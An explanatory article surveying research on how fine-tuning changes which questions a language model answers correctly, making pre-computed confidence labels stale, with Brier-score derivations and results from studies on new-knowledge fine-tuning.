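# Stale confidence labels: when fine-tuning changes what a language model knows

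## What is a confidence label, and how can it go stale?

A large language model's fluent wrong answers look much like its right ones. Developers therefore train some models to state a confidence alongside the answer, such as "80%", or to say "I don't know" when a correct answer is unlikely. Users and software rely on these statements to decide whether to trust an answer, look the matter up, or pass the question to a stronger model.

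Such training needs a confidence label for each question, which is the number the model should learn to state. Developers usually compute the label by putting the question to the model several times before training and counting the correct answers. The version they test is called the labeling model. Training may then change the model's answers as well as its stated confidence. A label can therefore go stale, which means that it matches the accuracy of an earlier version that nobody uses any more.

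### The recipe on one question

To make a confidence label, a developer might ask a model "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers can differ. If the model answers "Ouagadougou" six times, "Bamako" three times and "Niamey" once, six answers match the answer key, so the developer records a confidence label of 60%. The training example then consists of the question, an answer and the statement "Confidence: 60%". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce given target texts, adjusts the model's weights until it tends to produce "60%" at that point. Over thousands of questions, the model should learn which kinds of question it tends to get right, and so state a sensible confidence on questions outside the training set.

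Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the simplest version of this method in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They drew ten worked solutions per problem from small open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the share that matched the answer key as the label. They applied the training signal only to the words that state the confidence, so the reasoning and answer before those words were not trained directly.

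A recent variant comes from Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, who worked with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. He also sampled ten answers per question, but mapped the count to a percentage that stops short of certainty: no correct answers gave a label of 5%, and ten gave 95%. Of his 2,000 trivia questions, the model answered 963 correctly every time and 729 never, which left only 308 in between. Most labels in such a set start at one end of the scale, where accuracy can move in only one direction, and a question that goes from never right to always right leaves its label as wrong as a label can be. (Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of accuracy, an error that exists before any training and is separate from staleness.)

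### Which model supplied the labels

The approach dates from 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic problems (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*). For each type of problem, they drew 100 questions, measured the share that GPT-3 answered correctly before fine-tuning, and used that share as the label for all 100. They acknowledged that an easy question such as 10 × 10 could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model. Such a label is wrong before fine-tuning begins, so the error is not caused by staleness.

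Lin and colleagues' evaluation also ruled out staleness by design, because it scored the fine-tuned model's confidence against GPT-3's original answers. They justified this by arguing that confidence training on these problems was unlikely to improve accuracy very much. Assuming so little drift is reasonable for a model that knows little arithmetic and isn't taught any, but the assumption may not hold for other tasks.

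Two months later, researchers at Anthropic moved to labels for single questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled thirty answers per question from the pretrained model. If twenty were correct, the training set received twenty copies of the question marked "I know" and ten marked "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the entire model, with a small added output for the probability, which also changed the weights that had produced the thirty answers. They built their test labels by the same sampling procedure, so their scores appear to measure how well the classifier predicts the pretrained model's accuracy, not what the network could answer after fine-tuning.

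*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to refusal tuning, which is fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" on questions labeled unknown. The pretrained model answered each training question once. If the answer matched the key, the question counted as known and its training text ended with "I am sure"; otherwise the text ended with "I am unsure". A variant, R-Tuning-U, needs no answer key for this step. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled unsure.

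In the standard version of R-Tuning, the training text for an unknown question contains the correct answer, followed by "I am unsure". The same example therefore presents the missing fact and trains the model to express doubt about it. If the model learns the fact, the question is no longer unknown and the label is immediately out of date. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with the expression of uncertainty, so the text no longer contained the fact.

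In all three projects, the labels came from the model as it was before confidence training. Machine-learning researchers call data on-policy if it consists of the current model's outputs or is computed from them. A confidence label is therefore on-policy only until the first weight update after the developer computes it.

### The cost of a stale label

Let c0(q) be the probability that the labeling model answers question q correctly, and let c1(q) be the same probability for the trained model. The label for q is stale when the two differ. Small differences do little harm, so staleness is a matter of degree.

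Both quantities are defined for a fixed way of asking the question. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), defines known and unknown relative to one model's parameters, and separates facts that the model produces under any wording from facts that it produces only under some. A comparison of c0 with c1 must therefore use the same prompt, sampling settings and grading, since the effect of a change in wording could otherwise be mistaken for a change in knowledge.

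In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write both the correctness of a model's answer and the model's judgment of whether it can answer as functions of its current parameters. After an update, the new judgment should match the new correctness. A number stored in a training file does not change with the parameters, and Fu and colleagues warn against memorizing "a static question-level label detached from the current model state".

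The Brier score puts a price on the mismatch. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one; lower is better. Suppose that confidence training works perfectly, so that the model states exactly c0 on question q. The trained model answers correctly with probability c1, for a squared error of (1 − c0)², and wrongly with probability 1 − c1, for a squared error of c0². The expected score on the question is

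c1(1 − c0)² + (1 − c1)c0² = c1 − 2c0c1 + c0².

Adding and subtracting c1² turns this into

c1(1 − c1) + (c0 − c1)².

The first term arises because the outcome varies from one attempt to the next, and a model that states a single number per question cannot avoid it. The second term is the error added by staleness, and it is zero only when c0 equals c1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for any fixed confidence. The paper concerns models that claim high confidence almost everywhere, but the expression holds regardless of why the stated number is off.

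Three invented questions illustrate the size of the effect. Training doesn't change how well the model answers question A, teaches it the answer to question B, and makes it somewhat worse at question C.

| Question | c0 (the label) | c1 | c1(1 − c1) | (c0 − c1)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
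| Mean | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

This model would score 0.16 with up-to-date labels. Although it learned the old labels without error, it scores 0.30 with them, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 50% every time.

The staleness term squares each question's shift, so question B, which moved three times as far as question C, adds nine times as much to it. Mean accuracy in the example rose by 13 points, and the square of that is less than 0.02, while the actual staleness term is 0.13. The gap arises because gains on some questions cancel losses on others in the mean, but both add to the staleness term. An experiment that reports only accuracy before and after training therefore gives a lower bound on the staleness of the labels, which may be far below the actual value.

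A stale label causes different failures depending on whether it is too low or too high. On question B the label is too low, so the model will express doubt or refuse to answer, even though it now usually gets the question right. Fu and colleagues call it an omission when a model predicts that it cannot answer but its answer would be correct. The label on question C is too high, which can produce what they call an illusion, where the model predicts that it can answer and is wrong.

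Refusal tuning reduces the label to one of two values, so it goes stale only when the model's accuracy crosses the threshold between them. Suppose a question counts as known if the labeling model gets it right more than half the time. A rise in accuracy from 45% to 55% then makes the label wrong, while a much larger rise from 55% to 95% leaves it correct. Small changes in accuracy therefore affect only the labels of questions near the threshold.

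### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives right and wrong answers the same score. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a correctly answered question gets higher confidence than a wrongly answered one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

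Drift affects the two measures differently. Suppose training had lowered accuracy on all three questions above by 20 points, to 0.7 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. The old labels would now be poorly calibrated, overstating every accuracy by 20 points. But they would still rank A above C and C above B, as new labels would, so both sets would give an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC before training was 0.82; it can change slightly when accuracy does, even if the labels stay the same. A developer could correct the calibration by subtracting 20 points from each confidence the model states.

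The uneven drift in the table is harder to undo. The old labels rank C above B, but the trained model is twice as accurate on B as on C. New labels would give an AUROC of 0.76, while the old ones give 0.55, barely better than guessing. The old labels are also poorly calibrated, since the model is right 80% of the time where its stated confidence is 20%, and 40% of the time where it is 60%. No single correction applied to all the scores fixes this, because the 20% label needs to rise and the 60% label needs to fall.

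Uneven drift usually harms both calibration and AUROC, with two exceptions. AUROC does not fall if the questions keep their order, however unequal the shifts. And calibration compares confidence with accuracy across all answers given at the same confidence, so opposite shifts within such a group can cancel. Suppose two questions are both labelled 50%, and accuracy rises to 80% on the first and falls to 20% on the second. The group is still right half the time, so a calibration chart shows no problem. Yet each question's expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than it would be with an updated label, and the model cannot rank one question above the other. The Brier score reflects the harm in both exceptions, which is a good reason to compute it for each question.

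### Labels on questions and labels on answers

This discussion concerns confidence labels attached to questions rather than to particular answers. A question's label measures how likely a particular model is to answer it correctly, so the true value changes whenever the model's answers do. Whether a particular answer is correct is a fact about the world. Kadavath and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022 when they separated P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question, from P(True), the probability that a specific proposed answer is correct. They described the correctness of an answer as an external fact, even when the model had proposed that answer.

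In the Burkina Faso example, the question-level label is 60%, and it is stale once the trained model gets the capital right nine times in ten. The answer-level labels are "correct" for Ouagadougou and "wrong" for Bamako and Niamey. Fine-tuning can't change whether those labels are true, but it can change which answers the model gives. If the trained model stops producing Bamako and starts producing Bobo-Dioulasso, the country's second city, the label for Bamako is still accurate, but the training set has no label for the new mistake. How much this matters depends on whether the model has learned something general about wrong answers or has only memorized that particular answers are wrong.

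A model that judges each answer separately can also get a better Brier score, by stating 90% after Ouagadougou and 10% after Bamako, than c1(1 − c1), which is the best possible score for a model that states one number per question.

Some recent training targets mix the two kinds. Wang and colleagues sample 50 responses per question and set each response's target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own grade. With a success rate of 60%, a correct response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. Only the question-level half of the target can go stale, because it depends on the labeling model. If the success rate later changes by 20 points, the old target is off by only 10.

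Kadavath and colleagues raised the concern that a classifier producing question-level labels might learn only how hard a question is in general, and nothing about what its own model knows. They took two models of equal size with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Each model gave higher P(IK) to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points. The part of a label that reflects general difficulty should stay fairly accurate after fine-tuning, because obscure facts stay obscure. But if a model's confidence depends mostly on general difficulty, it may fail to rise for the obscure facts that fine-tuning has just taught the model.

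### Two sources of drift

Knowledge drift, a change during training in how often a model answers given questions correctly, can come from new facts in the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on company documents or recent events wants c1 to exceed c0 on questions about them. If the training succeeds, labels computed before the model learned the new facts become stale, whether the facts arrive in the same training run as the labels, as in R-Tuning, or in a later update. Labels computed afterwards reflect the new facts.

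The other source is the confidence training itself. It can alter the answers even if it contains no new facts, because the same weights produce both the answer and the stated confidence. Jang and colleagues restricted the training signal to the confidence words, which removes direct pressure on the answers, but the shared weights can still change. They described an optional penalty for departing from the original model's reasoning and answers, but left it off by default. They also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model still uses the added matrices to generate every answer, so LoRA alone does not keep c1 equal to c0 either. In Cacioli's run, which also used LoRA, trivia accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

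Fu and colleagues tested training on facts and training on confidence judgments separately, using seven open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training on facts raised accuracy in every model, by 2 to 12 points. Training on confidence judgments alone had effects ranging from a 14-point drop, in the smallest model, to a 3-point gain. These are changes in average accuracy, so they measure knowledge drift directly, but the staleness of labels can only be inferred from them.

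The two sources call for different precautions. New facts usually affect questions that a developer can list in advance from the training data, and the expected change is upward. The side effects of confidence training can fall on any question and go in either direction, so a developer can find them only by asking the trained model the same questions again.

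## How much does training on unfamiliar facts change what a model gets right?

Teaching a model new facts should make it more accurate on questions about those facts. But in several experiments, accuracy fell on questions that the training data didn't cover, including some the model had always answered correctly. A developer couldn't identify those questions from a list of the new facts, so their confidence labels can go stale unnoticed.

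None of the experiments described here trained a model to state its confidence. They measure how training changes what a model knows, and we can mostly only infer from this that confidence labels go stale. A study of LoRA comes closest to measuring staleness directly, because the researchers sorted the same questions into known and unknown both before and after training.

### Sorting questions by how well a model knows them

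*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements. The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google, and questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", built from entries in the Wikidata knowledge base. Before fine-tuning the model, they tested how reliably it could answer each question.

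They asked the model every question using ten different prompts, each of which began with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the greedy answer, which the model produces by always picking the most likely next word, and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to define four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
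|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer correct with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never correct, but a random draw sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

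The share of correct greedy answers is, in effect, a confidence label for a model that always gives its top answer. A HighlyKnown question would get a label of 100%, a MaybeKnown question a label between 0% and 100%, and all other questions 0%.

The Unknown category was mostly accurate. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Labeling with fewer than ten prompts put more answerable questions in the category, so a developer who labels with a single prompt will probably mark some known questions as unknown. Grading also added a little error because answers had to match the key exactly. Of 100 answers marked wrong, ten were paraphrases or differed from the key only in specificity.

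### More unknown facts, lower accuracy

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, and varied the share that came from the Unknown category. They updated all of the model's weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then the model answered every training question correctly, a stage they call convergence. They also reported results at early stopping, after 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on a separate set of development questions was highest.

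The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training set, so the model couldn't learn the test answers during fine-tuning. Any change in test accuracy must therefore have come from a change in how well the model used what it already knew.

At every training length, accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell more steeply with longer training. The largest loss was about 14 percentage points.

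In a training set of fixed size, more unknown facts also means fewer known ones, so the drop in accuracy might have come from a shortage of useful examples. To test this, the researchers deleted the unknown facts and retrained on the rest. With early stopping, deleting them made almost no difference. At convergence, the models trained without unknown facts did much better, and the advantage grew with the share deleted. This intervention shows that the unknown facts themselves cause the damage, most of it late in training.

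The timing fits the order in which the model learned. By early stopping it had fitted most of the known examples, meaning that it answered them correctly, but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. From then on, test accuracy declined as the model fitted more unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear regression over all their training sets and epochs:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples).

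If half the training examples are unknown to the model, fitting all of the unknown ones is associated with a loss of about 4 points in test accuracy. The two fractions account for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86).

The regression shows only a correlation. The number of fitted unknown examples grows with training time, so other effects of long training could explain part of the result. The deletion experiment addresses much of this concern, because models trained without unknown facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence.

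The damage also extended to kinds of question absent from the training set. On seven relations the researchers held back, the coefficients were +3.2 for fitted known examples and −3.0 for fitted unknown ones, with an R² of 0.95. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founder of an organization.

### The same results read as stale labels

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time, and on the natural mix of all four, again with 6,142 questions. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, with the early-stopping result before the slash and the result at convergence after it.

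| Training questions | HighlyKnown test questions | MaybeKnown test questions | All test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 | 40.5 / 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 | 43.6 / 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 | 39.2 / 35.4 |
| Unknown only | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 | 37.5 / 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 98.0 / 95.5 | 67.6 / 61.7 | 43.5 / 41.8 |

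Suppose the model had learned to state 100% confidence on every HighlyKnown question and kept doing so after this training. The study neither trained nor measured stated confidence, so the overconfidence figures here are hypothetical, calculated from the accuracies in the table. After training on unknown facts to convergence, the model would be right 55.8% of the time, so it would be overconfident by 44.2 points. With the natural mix, it would be overconfident by only 4.5 points.

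If a model always states 100% confidence, its expected Brier score equals its share of wrong answers, which is 0.442 after training on unknown facts and 0.045 after training on the natural mix. The part of the score due to staleness is the average of (c0 − c1)², which is at least 0.442² ≈ 0.195 in the first case and 0.045² ≈ 0.002 in the second.

Those minimums assume that accuracy fell equally on every question. If the model lost some answers completely and kept the others intact, staleness would account for all of the 0.442. The published averages fit either case.

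The change in prompt format can explain very little of the drop. The categories are based on prompts with solved examples, while the fine-tuned model answered plain questions. But the model trained only on HighlyKnown questions also answered plain questions, and it still scored 98.4%.

The drop in average accuracy understates the damage to what the model already knew. Between early stopping and convergence, the accuracy of the model trained on unknown facts fell 12 points over the whole test set but 40 points on HighlyKnown questions. The overall drop was smaller because about half the test questions were WeaklyKnown or Unknown, and the model already got almost all of those wrong.

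Fine-tuning can make labels in the middle of the scale inaccurate. At convergence, the model trained on MaybeKnown facts answered 68.2% of MaybeKnown questions correctly, while the model trained on Unknown facts answered 36.6% of the same questions correctly. Labels that suited one model would be off by an average of 32 points for the other, adding at least 0.10 to its Brier score. Early stopping kept accuracy on HighlyKnown questions at 95% or above with every training set, but still left a 17-point gap on MaybeKnown questions.

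### What it costs to avoid the damage

Early stopping works largely because it ends training before the model has learned most of the new facts. This is fine when those facts are incidental, as in a dataset meant to teach a question-answering format. But neither early stopping nor filtering out the unfamiliar facts helps much if the developer wants to teach the model those facts.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained a model on a half-known, half-unknown set of questions, replacing the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". With the real answers, test accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. With the replacements, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence, and 61.8% of its answers were correct in both cases.

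Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer therefore stayed about the same. Of all test questions, including those it refused to answer, the model got about 36% right at early stopping and 34% at convergence, fewer than the model trained on real answers. The replacement has an advantage for labels because, unlike the standard version of R-Tuning, it does not teach the model the facts that it labels unknown.

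### Ten new facts can be enough

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model, updated all its weights and trained for far longer than usual. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues tested LoRA, a lighter method that leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for ten epochs on 1 to 3,000 new facts.

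Their 21,036 questions came from DBpedia, another public knowledge base. The model initially answered 2,732 of them correctly with every prompt (HighlyKnown) and 14,373 with none (Unknown). After each training run, the researchers asked the model all the questions again with ten prompts and re-sorted the questions. In some runs, they added one or ten HighlyKnown facts to the training set for every new fact. The table shows how many of the 2,732 HighlyKnown questions became Unknown.

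| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | HighlyKnown questions that became Unknown | Share of 2,732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 409 | 15% |
| 50 | 0 | 392 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 314 | 11% |
| 500 | 1 | 802 | 29% |
| 500 | 10 | 1,134 | 42% |

These counts measure staleness almost directly. No one had trained the model on confidence labels, but a label computed from the same prompts would have gone from 100% to 0% on each of these questions. If the model's stated confidence had stayed at 100%, the 1,134 questions in the last row alone would add about 0.42 to the average Brier score over all 2,732. Chance variation between tests can explain little of this, since only five questions changed in the same way after training on a single fact.

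The losses did not rise steadily with the number of new facts. Training on ten new facts did more harm than training on 100, partly because the model had started to repeat itself. It answered "Alençon", a town in Normandy, 9,393 times, while the original model gave its most common answer 661 times. Adding known facts did not reliably prevent losses either. With 500 new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one did more harm than adding one, possibly in part because those runs contained far more training examples.

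Pletenev and colleagues also tracked every move between categories, including the MaybeKnown category in the middle. After 3,000 new facts with nothing added, their score for upward moves was 0.222 and their score for downward moves 0.235. A developer who checked only the balance would see almost no change, while a large number of labels had gone stale in each direction. (The new facts themselves were among the test questions, so many of the upward moves were intended.)

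Some of the gains didn't require new knowledge. The original model refused to answer about 15% of the questions, and after training on ten facts it never refused. In that run, the original model had refused to answer 21% of the questions that went from Unknown to HighlyKnown. The labels on those questions were too low for the trained model because it attempted more answers.

A few runs with Mistral-7B, another open model, gave milder results. After training on one new fact and one paraphrase of it, upward moves (0.159) outweighed downward ones (0.106). The balance of gains and losses evidently depends on the model as well as on the facts.

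### Where the damage falls, and when

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people to control which facts were new to the model. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the facts about 2,000 of these people and reserved 1,000 of them for testing. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs to answer questions about the other people.

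When all the fine-tuning questions were about people the model already knew, it answered 65.0% of the test questions about death years correctly. When the death-year questions in fine-tuning were about unknown people instead, this fell to 32.2%, while accuracy on birth years, majors and universities fell by less than 3 points. When the questions about one of those other three attributes were the ones about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by 26 to 30 points, and accuracy on any other fell by about 3 points at most.

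When the experiment was repeated with real facts from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell by an average of 36.9% on the type of question that had included new facts and 3.3% on the other types in the training set. It fell by 6.9% on a broader set of real questions. Question types that still had known examples in the training set were therefore better protected than questions outside it.

Known examples of the same kind also helped preserve accuracy. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. This may help explain why the natural mix did so little harm to HighlyKnown questions in the PaLM experiment, where most relations had plenty of known examples.

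The damage appears at different times in different experiments. Dang and colleagues found these losses after three epochs, although they estimate that the model needs about 20 to learn most of the unknown facts. PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at early stopping, after training only on unknown facts.

Results from a much smaller model also suggest that the damage happens early. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. The model lost much of what it knew about the original people within roughly the first hundred steps of fine-tuning, and learned about the new ones much more slowly. The loss was worse when there were more new people.

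Early stopping in the PaLM experiment came after roughly 240 to 480 steps, by which point the smaller model had already collapsed. PaLM 2-S is far larger, and its best-known facts may have appeared in many contexts during pretraining, which could make them harder to lose. None of these studies tests that explanation in isolation. For a small model or recently taught facts, though, it would be unwise to assume that the old labels are still accurate after a short fine-tuning run.

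Zucchet and colleagues also showed that the effect of fine-tuning depends on how new the people are to the model, not just on the additional training. Fine-tuning a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its original training data caused no sudden collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. Confidence labels computed for them before fine-tuning would now be too low.

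### How new facts could damage old answers

A language model recalls a fact in several steps. Suppose it is asked "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", about one of the invented people. Attention layers, which move information between words, first combine the parts of the name. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store many of the model's associations, then use the combined name to retrieve information about the person. A later attention layer selects the major from that information. New training could damage the stored association, or leave it intact and disrupt the steps that retrieve it.

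Zucchet and colleagues favour the explanation that training on unfamiliar facts damages stored associations. The model initially makes confident but wrong predictions about people who were not in its earlier training data. Correcting these predictions changes feed-forward weights that also help to store facts about the original people, so learning new facts corrupts old ones.

Two findings support this account. The model's attention patterns stayed almost constant while its accuracy on the original people collapsed. This is correlational evidence that a failure of attention was not the cause. The researchers also trained a toy network with no attention layers to link 8,192 random keys to values. Adding new pairs caused the same kind of collapse, and mixing in old pairs helped only partly, as it had in the language model. The toy network shows that overwriting is enough to produce this pattern,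 but the researchers did not intervene on the language model's feed-forward layers.

Dang and colleagues emphasize attention more. They measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name as it began to answer. The larger the share of unknown facts in training, the less attention the name received and the less accurate the answers became. Because this too is a correlation, they also intervened by adding a penalty during training that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before.

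With the penalty, the model lost much less accuracy, both on questions of the same kind as the new facts and on the broader set of real questions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. These results suggest that changes in the attention layers play some role, but they are hard to reconcile with the specific claim that the model errs because it attends less to the name. A penalty this strong might also help just by limiting how much the model can change.

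In a second intervention, Dang and colleagues trained the model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and was clearly better than when they shuffled the same examples together. The model recovered old answers even for attributes that the final known examples did not cover. If training on the unknown facts had erased those answers, a short run on other facts should not have brought them back.

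*From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) provides more evidence that a model can retain old answers it fails to give. Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions. At early stopping, the version trained on known facts scored 40.3% on plain test questions, and the version trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%, a gap of 12 points. Changing only the prompt, by adding solved examples, raised the scores to 43.5% and 41.6%. At convergence, the examples narrowed the gap from 14 points to 3.

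The examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must still have stored many of the facts it failed to produce when asked plainly. The result may slightly overstate how much the examples help, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. Rewording the questions without adding solved examples left a large gap.

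Solved examples do not always restore a lost answer. Pletenev and colleagues included four in every test prompt, and hundreds of HighlyKnown questions still became Unknown. Their examples may have been less helpful than those of Gong and colleagues, because they came from general trivia rather than from known facts in the training data. Together, the experiments suggest that training on new facts can both corrupt old associations and make intact ones harder to reach, though no one has measured how much each effect contributes.

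The distinction matters mainly when a developer checks whether a confidence label is still correct. If users will ask plain questions, the right accuracy figure for the model trained on unknown facts is 28.3%. Testing it with solved examples in the prompt would give 41.6%, which could make a stale label look current.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest another process, in which the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. That would explain why training on unfamiliar locations affected answers about founders, but they did not test the habit separately from forgetting. In the LoRA runs with 500 new facts, more than a fifth of the questions that fell from HighlyKnown to Unknown were answered with the answer to one of the new facts. The model was evidently applying newly learned answers to the wrong questions, which is consistent with such a habit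 but doesn't establish it.

Wording strongly affects where the errors spread. Dang and colleagues taught the model unknown facts through one reasoning task, then tested it on variants of that task. Performance fell by 25.6% on the original task and 18.8% on a light rewording. It fell by 16.6% on a question with similar words but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on one with the same meaning in different words. Because the researchers varied words and meaning separately, this is good evidence that shared wording spreads the errors, whatever the internal process.

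### Which labels are most at risk

A label of 0% on a fact that the training set teaches is easy to find, and it will almost certainly go stale if the training works. PaLM 2-S answered all its training questions correctly at convergence, and the LoRA model learned 98% of 3,000 new facts when Pletenev and colleagues added no other examples.

High confidence labels are harder to keep accurate for facts outside the training set. They are most likely to become too high when questions about those facts resemble the new ones in wording and subject, the training set includes no facts of that kind that the model already knew, and training continues until the model has learned the new facts. On this evidence, a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' birth years should worry that the model will become overconfident on questions it used to answer reliably about the birth years of historical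 figures.

Middle labels can move in either direction, and they shift even under training that doesn't change the high ones. They will rarely be as far off as the label on a newly taught fact, but a developer has less reason to trust them after any fine-tuning on facts.

The safest labels are low ones on facts that the training does not teach, since accuracy on Unknown test questions was 3.2% or less. Labels on distant subjects may also stay accurate. Llama scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning on known facts from EntityQuestions, and 66.1% after fine-tuning on unknown ones. But Pletenev and colleagues saw significant drops on the same exam when they added ten known facts or ten paraphrases for each new fact.

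## Does confidence training itself change the model's answers?

Confidence training can change a model's answers even when the training data contains no new facts. In most tests, accuracy barely changed or fell by up to about eight points, but on one multiple-choice exam it rose sharply.

Almost all of these figures are averages over a test set, so they measure knowledge drift directly, but staleness has to be inferred from them. To count stale labels question by question, a study would need a way to separate drift from sampling error, and none of the studies below included one.

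### The same loss with and without wrong answers

For the pre-registered run of his Gemma 3 4B study, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 training questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers, which might have made it less accurate. Accuracy on 1,000 other trivia questions still fell, from 57.2% to 49.6%. The confidence training also failed. Nearly every remaining label was high, so the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

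In a later run that was not pre-registered, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, including 893 on which the most common answer was wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774, while accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly the same drop as in the earlier run. Wrong answers in the training data are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. In both runs, he trained the model on its answers as well as its confidence, for three epochs with the same LoRA settings. Any of these choices could have caused the drop, but he varied none of them and used a single random seed.

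The drop is more than three times the standard error for a test of this size, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain it. It is less clear whether the confidence labels contributed. The trivia accuracy of a control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels could have shown this, but he doesn't report it.

As with the PaLM 2-S results, the average isn't enough to tell how stale the labels became. If the model had stated its old accuracy on each question as its confidence, staleness would have added at least 0.076² ≈ 0.006 to its Brier score. It would have added at least 0.076 if the model had gone from always right to always wrong on 7.6% of the questions.

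*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), a related project that shares code with the Gemma study, reached a more favourable conclusion. It covers three model families with six random seeds each, and describes its results as consistent with repairing stated confidence "without disrupting answer computation". It does not trace the effect to specific parts of the model, so this mechanism is still a hypothesis, and checking whether the answers changed still requires asking the model the questions again.

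### What the rise on MMLU measures

By contrast, the later Gemma run's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The training data contained only trivia questions and the model's own answers to them, so the model can hardly have learned the extra exam answers from that data. The rise must come from better use of knowledge it already had, or from how the exam was graded.

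The two percentages have different denominators. The program that extracted the chosen letter from each reply could read all 498 of the original model's replies but only 470 of the trained model's. The trained model's score of 77.4% matches 364 correct answers out of 470, but no whole number of correct answers out of 498 gives that score, so the calculation evidently left out the unreadable replies. Counting them as wrong lowers the score to 73.1% and the rise from 23 points to 19.

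Cacioli attributes the improvement to the confidence labels, because the control with shuffled labels scored only 56.1%. But the program could parse only 66 of the control's replies, and 56.1% corresponds to 37 correct answers out of those 66. Most of the other replies were long explanations. The questions that drew a parseable reply may well differ in difficulty from the rest, so the control's accuracy on the whole exam is unknown.

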